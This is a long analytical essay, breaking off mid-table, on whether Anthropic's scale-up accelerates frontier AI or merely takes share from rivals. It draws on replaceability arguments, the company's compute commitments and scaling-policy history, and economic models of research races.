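# Does Anthropic's growth speed up frontier AI, or only take share from its rivals?

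## What it means to say Anthropic speeds up AI

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others, it works at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI at a given time. Critics object that its rapid growth makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The usual defense is that without that growth, other labs would have rented the chips, hired the researchers and built similar models at about the same time.

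Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company can move the whole industry toward safer practices, and has more influence when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension. He doesn't give the size of the acceleration there, though it matters a lot. His statement would be true whether the field sped up by one week or two years.

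### Three different questions

A counterfactual is what would have happened had one stated thing been different. Arguments about Anthropic often go astray because nobody states the thing. At least three versions are in circulation:

1. Anthropic was never founded.
2. Anthropic exists, but it stayed small or stayed behind the frontier.
3. Anthropic cuts back now, alone, while its rivals carry on.

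Amodei's essay touches on all of them. He writes that Anthropic could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it "didn't exist". This claim is about founding the company, and it concerns risk rather than pace. His remark about being ahead compares a leading Anthropic with a trailing one. He also describes steps Anthropic has taken unilaterally, including delaying the training of its next model. These steps bear on what happens when one company cuts back alone. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that the company would not pace the frontier on its own.

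The answers can differ even for a single data center. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from SpaceX, which had absorbed the rival lab xAI. According to InterCapital, an investment firm, the contract also covers part of a sister site, costs $1.25 billion a month, and lets either side leave with 90 days' notice.

Someone could consistently hold that founding Anthropic barely changed the pace of AI, that scaling it up changed the pace a good deal, and that cutting back alone would now change very little. If nobody had founded Anthropic, its founders, who came from OpenAI, and their later recruits might well have spent the past five years there or at Google. Some other lab would probably be using Colossus 1 today, with help from people who now work on Claude. If Anthropic had been founded but stayed the size of a research group, rivals could still have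 had the chips, but not Anthropic's staff, and they would have faced no large competitor selling Claude. If Anthropic gave notice on its Colossus 1 lease tomorrow, SpaceX would get the site back in three months and could rent it to someone else, but rivals would still know what Claude can do and what customers will pay for it.

The main question is what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed small. This comparison isolates the decision to scale, which is what critics and defenders dispute. It also requires less guesswork than imagining a world without Anthropic, which would mean guessing where several thousand people would work instead. Roughly, the smaller Anthropic would still spend as much on computing each year as the real one did in 2023. *Leading AI companies*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that amount at $433 million. The real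 company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Speed-up and share-taking

The pace of frontier AI is how soon any developer first reaches each new level of capability. Anthropic speeds up AI to the extent that it makes these capabilities arrive earlier than they otherwise would. Growth that would otherwise have gone to rivals only takes share from them and leaves the pace unchanged.

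Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that if Anthropic secured too little computing capacity, its customers could go to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is close to share-taking, because those customers would pay for some company's frontier model either way. Money from a customer who would have bought no AI without Claude, however, can pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

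Anthropic's defenders usually appeal to replaceability, the claim that if one actor stepped back, others would do much the same work at much the same time. The replacement share, r, measures part of this claim. It is the fraction of Anthropic's chips, money and staff that rival frontier labs would have used if Anthropic were absent. If Anthropic holds a share s of all the resources frontier labs use, removing it would reduce that total by a fraction s × (1 − r). For example, if s were 0.2 and r were 0.75 (both invented figures), the reduction would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. With the same s, the reduction would range from zero when r is 1 to the full 20% when r is 0.

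The formula can mislead because it is so simple. For example, r may differ between chips and people. SpaceX can lease a data center to a new tenant within months, whereas a researcher who came to Anthropic for its safety work might never have joined OpenAI. Amodei writes that many recruits came because of some responsible practice that Anthropic was known for, which suggests some might not have joined a rival. But he also asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down, so at least some had other offers.

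A 5% loss of resources also doesn't mean 5% slower progress, and r measures only resources. If Claude's success frightens rivals into working faster, or if they learn from Anthropic's research, Anthropic can speed up AI even when r is 1. A low r can also overstate the speed-up. Where Anthropic only repeats what OpenAI has already done, removing it might delay nothing, however low r is.

Another way to measure the speedup is lead time, the months between one developer reaching a capability level and the next developer reaching it. If Anthropic reaches a level in March and OpenAI reaches it in June, the simplest estimate is that Anthropic sped up that advance by three months. That estimate is too high if OpenAI would have had some of Anthropic's chips and staff in Anthropic's absence, and too low if OpenAI only got there by June because it followed Claude's example. Lead times at successive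 levels also can't be added together. A company that is three months ahead at each of ten levels has moved the frontier forward by about three months, not thirty.

### How chips become better models

Developers use some of their chips, called research compute, to train new models and run the many smaller experiments that guide that training. They use other chips, called inference compute, to run finished models for paying users, and the revenue pays for more chips of both kinds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, a little over two dollars for every dollar spent on computing.

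That loop is why revenue is relevant to the pace of AI development. It is also why a company's total computing capacity is only a loose guide to its research, because a lab can double its chips and use most of the new ones to serve customers.

A data center's capacity is often given in gigawatts, meaning the electric power its computing equipment can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Computing capacity is also often given in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit speed. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the researcher Josh You estimated that Anthropic had at least one million H100e at the end of 2025, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The number of H100e per gigawatt keeps rising because newer chips do more computation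 per watt.

### The scale-up, 2021 to 2026

Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic in 2021. The company released the first Claude to the public in March 2023, the third generation in March 2024 and the fourth in May 2025. Releases then came faster. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, and by late October 2026 Mowshowitz was comparing how users had responded to Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, with another model, Fable, also on sale.

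Revenue grew even faster. It is usually measured by run rate, which scales up a recent month or so of sales to a full year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor guide based on the company's announcements, puts the run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by September. It then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. By October 31 it was about $81 billion, according to the amended prospectus of November 10, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Run rates make a growing company look bigger and rest on internal data. Recorded revenue, which is more reliable, was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

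The computing deals came in a rush. Amazon and Google were the main suppliers from early on, and in November 2025 Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The larger agreements date from 2026:

- In April, Anthropic announced a deal with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of the year. Anthropic is committing more than $100 billion to Amazon's technology over ten years.
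- Also in April, it signed a multi-gigawatt expansion with Google. By September 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, took remarks by the chipmaker Broadcom to imply 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 in 2028.
- In May came Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, about 300 megawatts in all according to Particle News. Further SpaceX deals followed, and by October the total had reached as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.
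- Around the end of September, Anthropic began signing leases for data centers of its own, under a program called Anthropic Direct. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

The November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. 22V Research outlines how capacity could grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, though it says its timing could be off. To help pay for this, Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. The underwriters then exercised an option to buy another 147 million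 shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

So most of the scale-up has not happened yet. Evidence from the years up to 2026 is about an Anthropic with a few gigawatts, and it may be a poor guide to one with thirty.

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on two items. The larger was $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, at prices well above its long-term rates. Most chips that a company can rent at short notice already exist, so outbidding others for them looks like taking share, at least at first. An order for 2028 is more ambiguous, since a chipmaker can expand production to meet it.

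### Released models, internal models and the missing experiment

Outsiders can tell when a model was released, but usually not when it first worked inside the company, and the choice of date can change which company appears to have been ahead. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while a rival finishes an equally good one in March and releases it in April. The rival is two months ahead by release date, but Anthropic is two months ahead by completion date.

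Which date matters depends on how Anthropic is supposed to affect the pace. The release date matters for competitive pressure, because rivals and customers mostly react to what they can see and use. Internal models matter for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, because a company can use a new model in its own research long before selling it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in the first November amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A developer can interrupt the process with a waiting period, a set time after training during which its staff may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Holding back a release may slow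 rivals' reactions, but research inside the company goes on as before.

No experiment can settle how large any of these effects is, because nobody can observe an otherwise identical world where Anthropic stayed small. The other labs can't serve as a comparison group, since they compete with Anthropic for chips and people and change their plans when it does something new. Much of the relevant information is also private or comes from interested parties. For instance, the 1.4-gigawatt estimate of Anthropic's capacity came from its closest competitor.

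A long, complete halt by Anthropic would be the closest thing to a test of whether it speeds up AI. But it would show only what happens when Anthropic cuts back alone, after rivals have watched Claude succeed for years, not what those rivals would have built, or when, if Anthropic had stayed small.

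## Arguments over whether rivals would fill Anthropic's place

Nobody can test whether rivals would fill Anthropic's place, and the two sides often argue about different questions. Anthropic's defenders mostly ask whether the company should stop now, on its own, while its critics are more likely to ask whether it should ever have started.

### Stopping alone

A clear statement that rivals would carry on comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. They warn that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and they want the world to have the option of slowing down. Fortune (2026) described this as a call for an industrywide pause. But Favaro and Clark expect little from a pause by one lab. It could begin immediately, they write, but it would only "change who the front-runner is", without starting the wider deliberation they want.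 Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Several well-funded labs work at or near the frontier.
2. If one of them stops, the others keep going, and whoever keeps going may inherit the lead.
3. So a pause does much good only if several labs, in several countries, stop together and can check on each other.

The second premise is plausible, but as an argument about pace it overlooks the delay when a new front-runner starts from further back than the old one. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and stops for good. The frontier then stands still for up to three months while the second lab catches up, and afterwards it moves at the second lab's speed. The wait would be shorter if that lab took over Anthropic's chips. If Anthropic isn't ahead, its stopping wouldn't change the front-runner. Favaro and Clark don't estimate how long the delay would be.

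Their main worry, though, is that even a long slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same, but they concede that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, so this condition may not be met for years.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that stopping alone is pointless. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that days earlier the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Anthropic may still be right, but its claim shouldn't count for much without outside evidence.

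### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic once promised something close to pausing on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. The summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

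Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains the promise. Anthropic explains that it faces a collective action problem because the risk to society depends on every developer, not just one. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

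This is a forecast, and Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation had not yet arisen. The forecast is about danger, which can rise even while progress slows. If the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, it might well be slower than Anthropic's.

In an appendix to the same policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment, as needed, if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect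 from July, kept the appendix.

A delay by the leader makes sense only if rivals can't immediately do the same work. So Anthropic's own position is that rivals would fill the leader's place if they are close behind, but not if they are far behind. That seems right, and it means the dispute is over how far ahead the leader is rather than over principle.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause probably changed the pace of AI very little. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research organization GovAI, that the old policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.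 Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still saw a broken commitment. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

Even if rivals took over every chip, a lone pause by Anthropic could slow AI by leading governments to slow everyone down. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred others to address the collective problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, doubts that a pause would have this effect. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes a wide range of situations in which a company can no longer show that risks are low but can't persuade the public that they are high. He thinks a pause in those situations would mostly look like a false alarm.

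For example, Anthropic (2026) wrote when announcing the new policy that its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but that even an extensive laboratory trial had left the size of the risk unclear. Karnofsky allows that pausing unilaterally to warn of the danger could one day be the best option, but no one knows whether politicians would listen.

### Karnofsky's case for a careful lab

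Karnofsky has also made a more general case for having a company like Anthropic at the frontier. He cofounded Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and says he isn't neutral. His *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four kinds of work that could reduce the risk from AI. The others are research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, standards and monitoring, and information security.

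In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded with him in July 2025, Karnofsky said what he would expect if Anthropic dropped out. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Many people in AI want to win and don't share his view of the dangers. They would treat Anthropic's exit as good news, and some would find recruiting easier.
2. They would take up the investment and a lot of the talent.
3. Some people work on AI capabilities only because they want safety-minded companies at the frontier. Those people would stop, so fewer people in total would do the work.
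4. AI would therefore advance a little more slowly, but the world would lose the safety benefits that only a competitive frontier company can provide.

The third step matters most here, because it means one of the best-known defenders of Anthropic's strategy doesn't believe in full replaceability. He told Wiblin to expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down" if everyone in the world who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. If he is right, removing Anthropic alone should do less. But he gave no number, and "slight" could mean a few weeks or most of a year.

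Karnofsky doesn't accept the common picture of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. But there is some evidence for that picture. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. It sounds as if they might slow down if every company had to.

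His argument can still hold, since it requires only that some strong companies would rather race. In his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post, he says that companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would treat a slowdown as an opportunity, but he doesn't name them. If Google is one of them and would gladly take the lead, Anthropic's place might be filled in weeks, but it could take much longer if he means only the companies in fourth and fifth place.

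The interview is also getting old. It came before most of Anthropic's growth, and rivals would have far more to absorb today.

Dario Amodei sometimes discusses replaceability in terms of countries rather than companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This doesn't follow if only Anthropic stops, because OpenAI and Google would still be building AI. He also argues that democratic countries could coordinate to slow down without giving up the American lead, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If that's true, authoritarian countries would not immediately do the work that democratic countries delayed.

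### The founders' earlier work

Some critics say the speed-up began before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which language models improve as their size, data and computing increase. GPT-3 followed later that year and was ten times as large as any earlier model of its type.

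Defenders of Anthropic's founders usually argue that another company would soon have done what they did. Critics reply that for years nobody did. Google had invented the transformer, the design that large language models are built on, but it treated these models as an emergency only after ChatGPT became hugely popular in late 2022. Chinese companies and investors also held back until then. These critics say the founders first removed the main obstacles to fast progress, then made things worse by starting Anthropic to compete with OpenAI.

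This is a serious historical challenge to replaceability, because removing the only lab that believes in an approach might delay it by years. But it applies less to Anthropic, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 came before the company and would exist without it. Their developers were hard to replace when other labs didn't believe in scaling, but every frontier lab now does and spends billions of dollars on it. If the founders did help to start the race, they also made each later entrant, including their own company, easier to replace.

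### Second-order effects

A better objection to Karnofsky's playbook is that we know too little about the counterfactual to say that "others would have done it anyway." That argument also covers only the work that Anthropic does itself. A new competitor can show investors that it's possible to catch the leader, which may draw in money for more competitors. It can also force the leader to respond to each new feature. One guess from 2023 was that Anthropic's existence had brought AI forward by three to five months in the space of nine months, mostly by prompting OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early.

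That guess is weak because it assumes that releasing a product earlier also makes later advances in capabilities come earlier. Even if OpenAI released ChatGPT three months early, the models of 2026 did not necessarily arrive three months early too.

Whether an earlier ChatGPT would have brought later AI progress forward depends largely on what investors respond to. If they respond to excitement, and the delay after that is mainly the time it takes to hire people and build data centers, then much of what followed would have happened earlier too. If they respond to how good the best visible model is, GPT-4 would have brought in much the same money when it appeared, whatever the date of ChatGPT. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since investors care about both excitement and revenue.

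Critics add that early gains compound, because better AI helps build the next AI. Defenders can answer that much of what a launch brings forward would have happened anyway, well before AI reached the capabilities people worry about. On that view, starting three months earlier would make those capabilities arrive at most three months sooner.

In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Without Anthropic, it would still have had strong reason to fund another lab, because it had a cloud business to defend against Microsoft, which could sell OpenAI's models. But few labs could compete with OpenAI at the time, and the most obvious one, Google DeepMind, belonged to another of Amazon's cloud rivals. The money might well have gone to a weaker lab or to Amazon's own models.

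Amazon could then have spent the same $4 billion elsewhere and advanced frontier AI less. So an investor who finds somewhere else to put the money doesn't necessarily raise the replacement share, r.

Many people who worry about AI but don't regard Anthropic as a villain take a middle view. They think it speeds up AI a little, mainly by putting pressure on OpenAI. If a company has only two or three real competitors, each one gives it a reason to ship sooner and test less. This holds even if its managers don't care about catastrophic risk, because without that pressure they would take time to fix ordinary bugs and security holes.

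This view works even if r is 1, but the pressure it describes is mainly on release dates. Shipping a finished model in March rather than May doesn't by itself make the next one easier to train, although the extra revenue and user data may help. People inside rival labs are best placed to say whether Claude changed their research plans as well as their launch plans.

### Racing to the top

Anthropic has changed how it describes its own effect on the pace of AI progress. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. It also said it had trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

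In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3. In Anthropic's own comparisons, the largest version beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Some people who followed the company complained that its leaders had given them the impression that the company would stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Others answered that Anthropic had never publicly promised this.

Both sides were partly right. Anthropic's 2023 statement that it did not wish to raise the rate of AI progress was weaker than a promise never to lead, and a model somewhat better than GPT-4, released a year later, may not have raised the rate at all. Still, few readers of that statement would have predicted that Anthropic would come to treat leading as an advantage for its mission.

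Anthropic's current justification is what Amodei calls the race to the top. He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting something like market forces spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they notice when they lose recruits, or sometimes customers, because of something Anthropic does well. Anthropic has more of this influence when it leads, which creates the tension Amodei admits between leading and not speeding up the field.

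Some evidence suggests that other companies follow Anthropic's lead on safety. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so since. But Anthropic had also expected its capability thresholds to help create agreement about the risks, and it now says this mostly didn't happen.

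In September 2023, when Anthropic published the policy that so many companies copied, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model on sale. This counts against the idea that Anthropic has to lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, builds his objection on that concession. He says that Anthropic races toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad tradeoff, especially when a company could run the safety race from second place in the race to superintelligence.

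Amodei more or less grants the first part of this. Whether the trade-off is a poor one depends on how much the safety race achieves, which is a separate matter from pace. Mowshowitz's alternative might also slow AI less than it seems, because a company in second place still buys chips, hires researchers and worries the leader. If a company gives up a lead of a few weeks, it delays AI by about that long, plus however much its lead had hurried others.

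The objection is a problem for defenders who think Anthropic's example can change its rivals' safety practices but not their products. They need to explain the difference, because rivals surely have a stronger incentive to copy a product that earns billions than to copy a safety policy. Amodei accepts that Anthropic can influence both.

### Customers, chips and researchers

Rivals would have to replace at least three things to fill Anthropic's place, though both sides tend to treat them as a single thing. Evidence about one of them may be of little use in judging the others.

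Customers are probably the easiest part of Anthropic's business for rivals to take over. If Claude disappeared, many of its users would switch to a model from OpenAI or Google and take their spending with them. But rivals would need chips to serve these new users. Without them, they might have to take computing power away from research, and Anthropic's absence could slow them down for a while.

Other users would quickly take over existing chips, but these would not always be frontier labs, since banks and drug companies can rent chips too. The outcome is less certain for chips that have not been made yet.

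It is least certain whether rivals would have gained Anthropic's researchers. Karnofsky in effect argues, in his interview with Wiblin, that capital is easy to replace but safety-minded talent isn't. Suppose, to use invented figures, that rivals would have gained 90% of Anthropic's customers, 80% of its chips and 50% of its researchers. A defender who proved the customer figure would still not have shown that research would go on as before without Anthropic, and a critic who proved the researcher figure would not have shown that it would slow by much.

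Whether researchers or chips matter more depends on which are scarcer. Favaro and Clark believe that large-scale AI research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how soon it gets results. Fortune repeats their figure that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. If research is becoming a matter of tools and chips, losing some safety-minded researchers would matter less than Karnofsky thought in 2025, and who got the chips would matter more.

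But Claude is one of those tools. Rivals can buy the released versions where Anthropic's terms permit, but they can't use the internal ones. They would have to use their own models instead, and how good those are again depends on how far behind the rivals are.

Several of these premises can be tested with data. Dated test results can show how closely other labs follow Anthropic, at least for released models. Chip prices, contracts and order backlogs can show whether someone else was waiting for the capacity Anthropic took. Spending records can show whether companies that buy Claude spend less on other models or just spend more overall. For researchers, it would help to know what other offers they had when they joined and where they go when they leave, but Anthropic knows much more about that than it publishes. The times when Anthropic held something back, including the training delay it announced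 in November 2026, show more directly what rivals do.

Other premises will stay matters of judgment. No data can settle which lab Amazon would have backed in 2023, or how long Google would have waited if a few people at OpenAI had decided against building GPT-3. The claim that a long, costly pause by a leading lab would get governments' attention can't be tested until a lab tries it.

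## What economic and game-theoretic models of races predict

Economists have been building mathematical models of research races since at least the 1970s. In these models, adding another strong competitor usually brings discovery sooner, but the models differ on whether the other competitors then work harder or ease off. That difference matters a good deal for whether rivals would fill Anthropic's place if it were absent.

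### Patent races

In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to succeed earns anything. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, set one up roughly like this:

1. There are n identical firms. Each makes a single payment, x, at the start.
2. A larger payment buys a better monthly chance of success, h(x), which stays the same until some firm succeeds.
3. The first firm to succeed wins a prize, V. The others lose what they paid.
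4. The firms' chances add up, so the expected wait for the discovery is 1/(n × h(x)) months.

If four labs each have a 2% chance of success per month, the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.08, or 12.5 months. Removing one lab raises it to 16.7 months if the other three don't change their spending. In Loury's model, however, a firm with fewer rivals invests more, because the same spending is more likely to win the prize. If that raised each remaining lab's chance to 2.3% (an invented figure), the wait would rise only to 14.5 months.

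Loury finds that adding firms to a race always brings the discovery forward, even though each firm invests less, provided that firms cut back only slightly when one of them invests more. This condition comes close to assuming that rivals never fully offset a firm's investment, since it excludes rivals who respond strongly enough to do so.

A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*. Their firms pay a fixed cost at the start, then pay x continuously until one of them wins. This change reverses Loury's result about individual firms, and each firm now invests more when it has more rivals.

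The reason is visible in the formulas for a firm's expected profit. Let a be the combined monthly chance of all its rivals, and d the rate at which it discounts future money. Then expected profit is:

- V × h/(a + h + d) − x in Loury's model
- (V × h − x)/(a + h + d), minus the fixed cost, in Lee and Wilde's

Adding rivals raises a, the combined chance per month that a firm's rivals succeed. In Loury's model, this lowers the expected value of a research program but not its cost, so each firm buys less research. In Lee and Wilde's model, it also lowers the expected cost, because firms stop paying when the race ends, which will probably be sooner. The expected cost of spending an extra dollar a month falls by more than the expected benefit, so each firm spends more. Their model therefore predicts that if one of the four labs disappeared, the other three would spend less. If each remaining lab's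 chance of success fell to 1.8% a month, the expected wait for the first success would be 18.5 months.

With these numbers, removing one lab lengthens the race by two months in Loury's model and by six in Lee and Wilde's. AI labs' spending resembles the spending in both models. Anthropic's long-term computing commitments are like Loury's payment, since it owes most of the money however the race goes. Its salaries and its short-notice lease on Colossus 1 are more like the spending in Lee and Wilde's model. In Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the number of firms makes no difference.

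Other assumptions in these models fit AI badly. Firms can buy as much research as they like without raising its price, so a new firm doesn't take resources from its rivals. Frontier labs compete for a limited supply of chips, at least in the short run, and some of the chips a new lab uses would otherwise have gone to the others. The first lab to reach a capability level also gets no patent on it, so OpenAI can build a model as good as Claude and sell it to the same customers.

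Competition can slow innovation when firms don't have exclusive rights to their discoveries. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, Gilbert (2006) describes a model in which firms do research to cut their production costs and can't stop others from making the same discovery. With more firms, total research spending rises, but each firm spends less and costs fall by less, because firms duplicate each other's research. The model is probably too pessimistic for AI, where labs do learn from each other, but it shows that more spending needn't mean more progress.

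### Stolen business and the inverted U

A new firm usually takes some of its sales from existing firms. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect and define it as each existing firm selling less after a newcomer arrives. Total sales still rise in their main model, so only some of the newcomer's sales come from its rivals.

In one of their examples, identical firms choose how much to produce in a market with a straight-line demand curve. With N firms, each sells 1/(N + 1) of the maximum total. When a fourth firm enters, total sales rise from 3/4 to 4/5 of the maximum, a gain of 1/20, while the newcomer sells 1/5. So a quarter of the newcomer's sales add to the total, and the other three quarters come from its rivals.

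Mankiw and Whinston's own concern was economic welfare. Too many firms enter because a newcomer earns revenue from sales it takes from rivals, even though society doesn't gain from the switch. In the same example, if three firms would be best, seven enter. When products differ, too few firms can enter, since a new product may serve people whom the existing ones didn't suit.

In the AI market, business stealing means taking share from rivals. But the model covers only sales, not the effect on research. A rival that loses sales has less money for research but more reason to spend what it has.

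Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found both effects in data on 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further, forming an upside-down U. The pattern held when they used privatizations, antitrust actions and the European single market to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused.

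The proposed explanation is that the effect of competition depends on how close firms are in technology. Firms with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, and they try harder when competition is fierce. A firm that has fallen behind has less reason to catch up if fierce competition would reduce its profits once it did. Industries with closely matched firms innovated more, and the inverted U between competition and innovation was steeper in those industries.

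Frontier labs seem closely matched, which suggests that one more competitor would push the others to do more. The curve relating competition to innovation is harder to apply. Among British companies in the 1970s and 1980s, innovation peaked where profit margins were about 5%. Anthropic had an operating loss of about 3% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which would put it past the peak, where more competition means less innovation. But that comparison is probably misleading, because Anthropic's losses came largely from buying computing power in a hurry rather than from a price war. The British data also can't establish which side of the peak AI is on.

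### Skimping on safety

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not model how soon AI arrives, though it is often cited as evidence that more labs mean faster AI. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level.

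Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1, no team knows any team's capability (including its own), and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Then every team chooses a safety level of 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. Adding teams also raises the risk when every team knows every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to get ahead.

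The model predicts that an additional lab will usually make the others cut corners. If cutting corners saves time, AI would presumably arrive sooner too, but the model gives no way to estimate how much sooner. One can cite this paper to argue that Anthropic makes rivals less careful, but not that it brings forward the date of superintelligence.

### Models of today's labs

Several economists have recently written models that do include speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of advanced AI forward. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also raises total speed, because the firms move resources out of safety. A fixed pool is the case where r is 1 and rivals would have used all of Anthropic's chips, so the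 model weakens the usual defense of Anthropic by showing that an extra competitor can speed up AI even then.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a related idea. His labs choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research. Going slower gives safety research time to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it also lowers a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. He measures how long the labs take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

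| Number of labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 18 |
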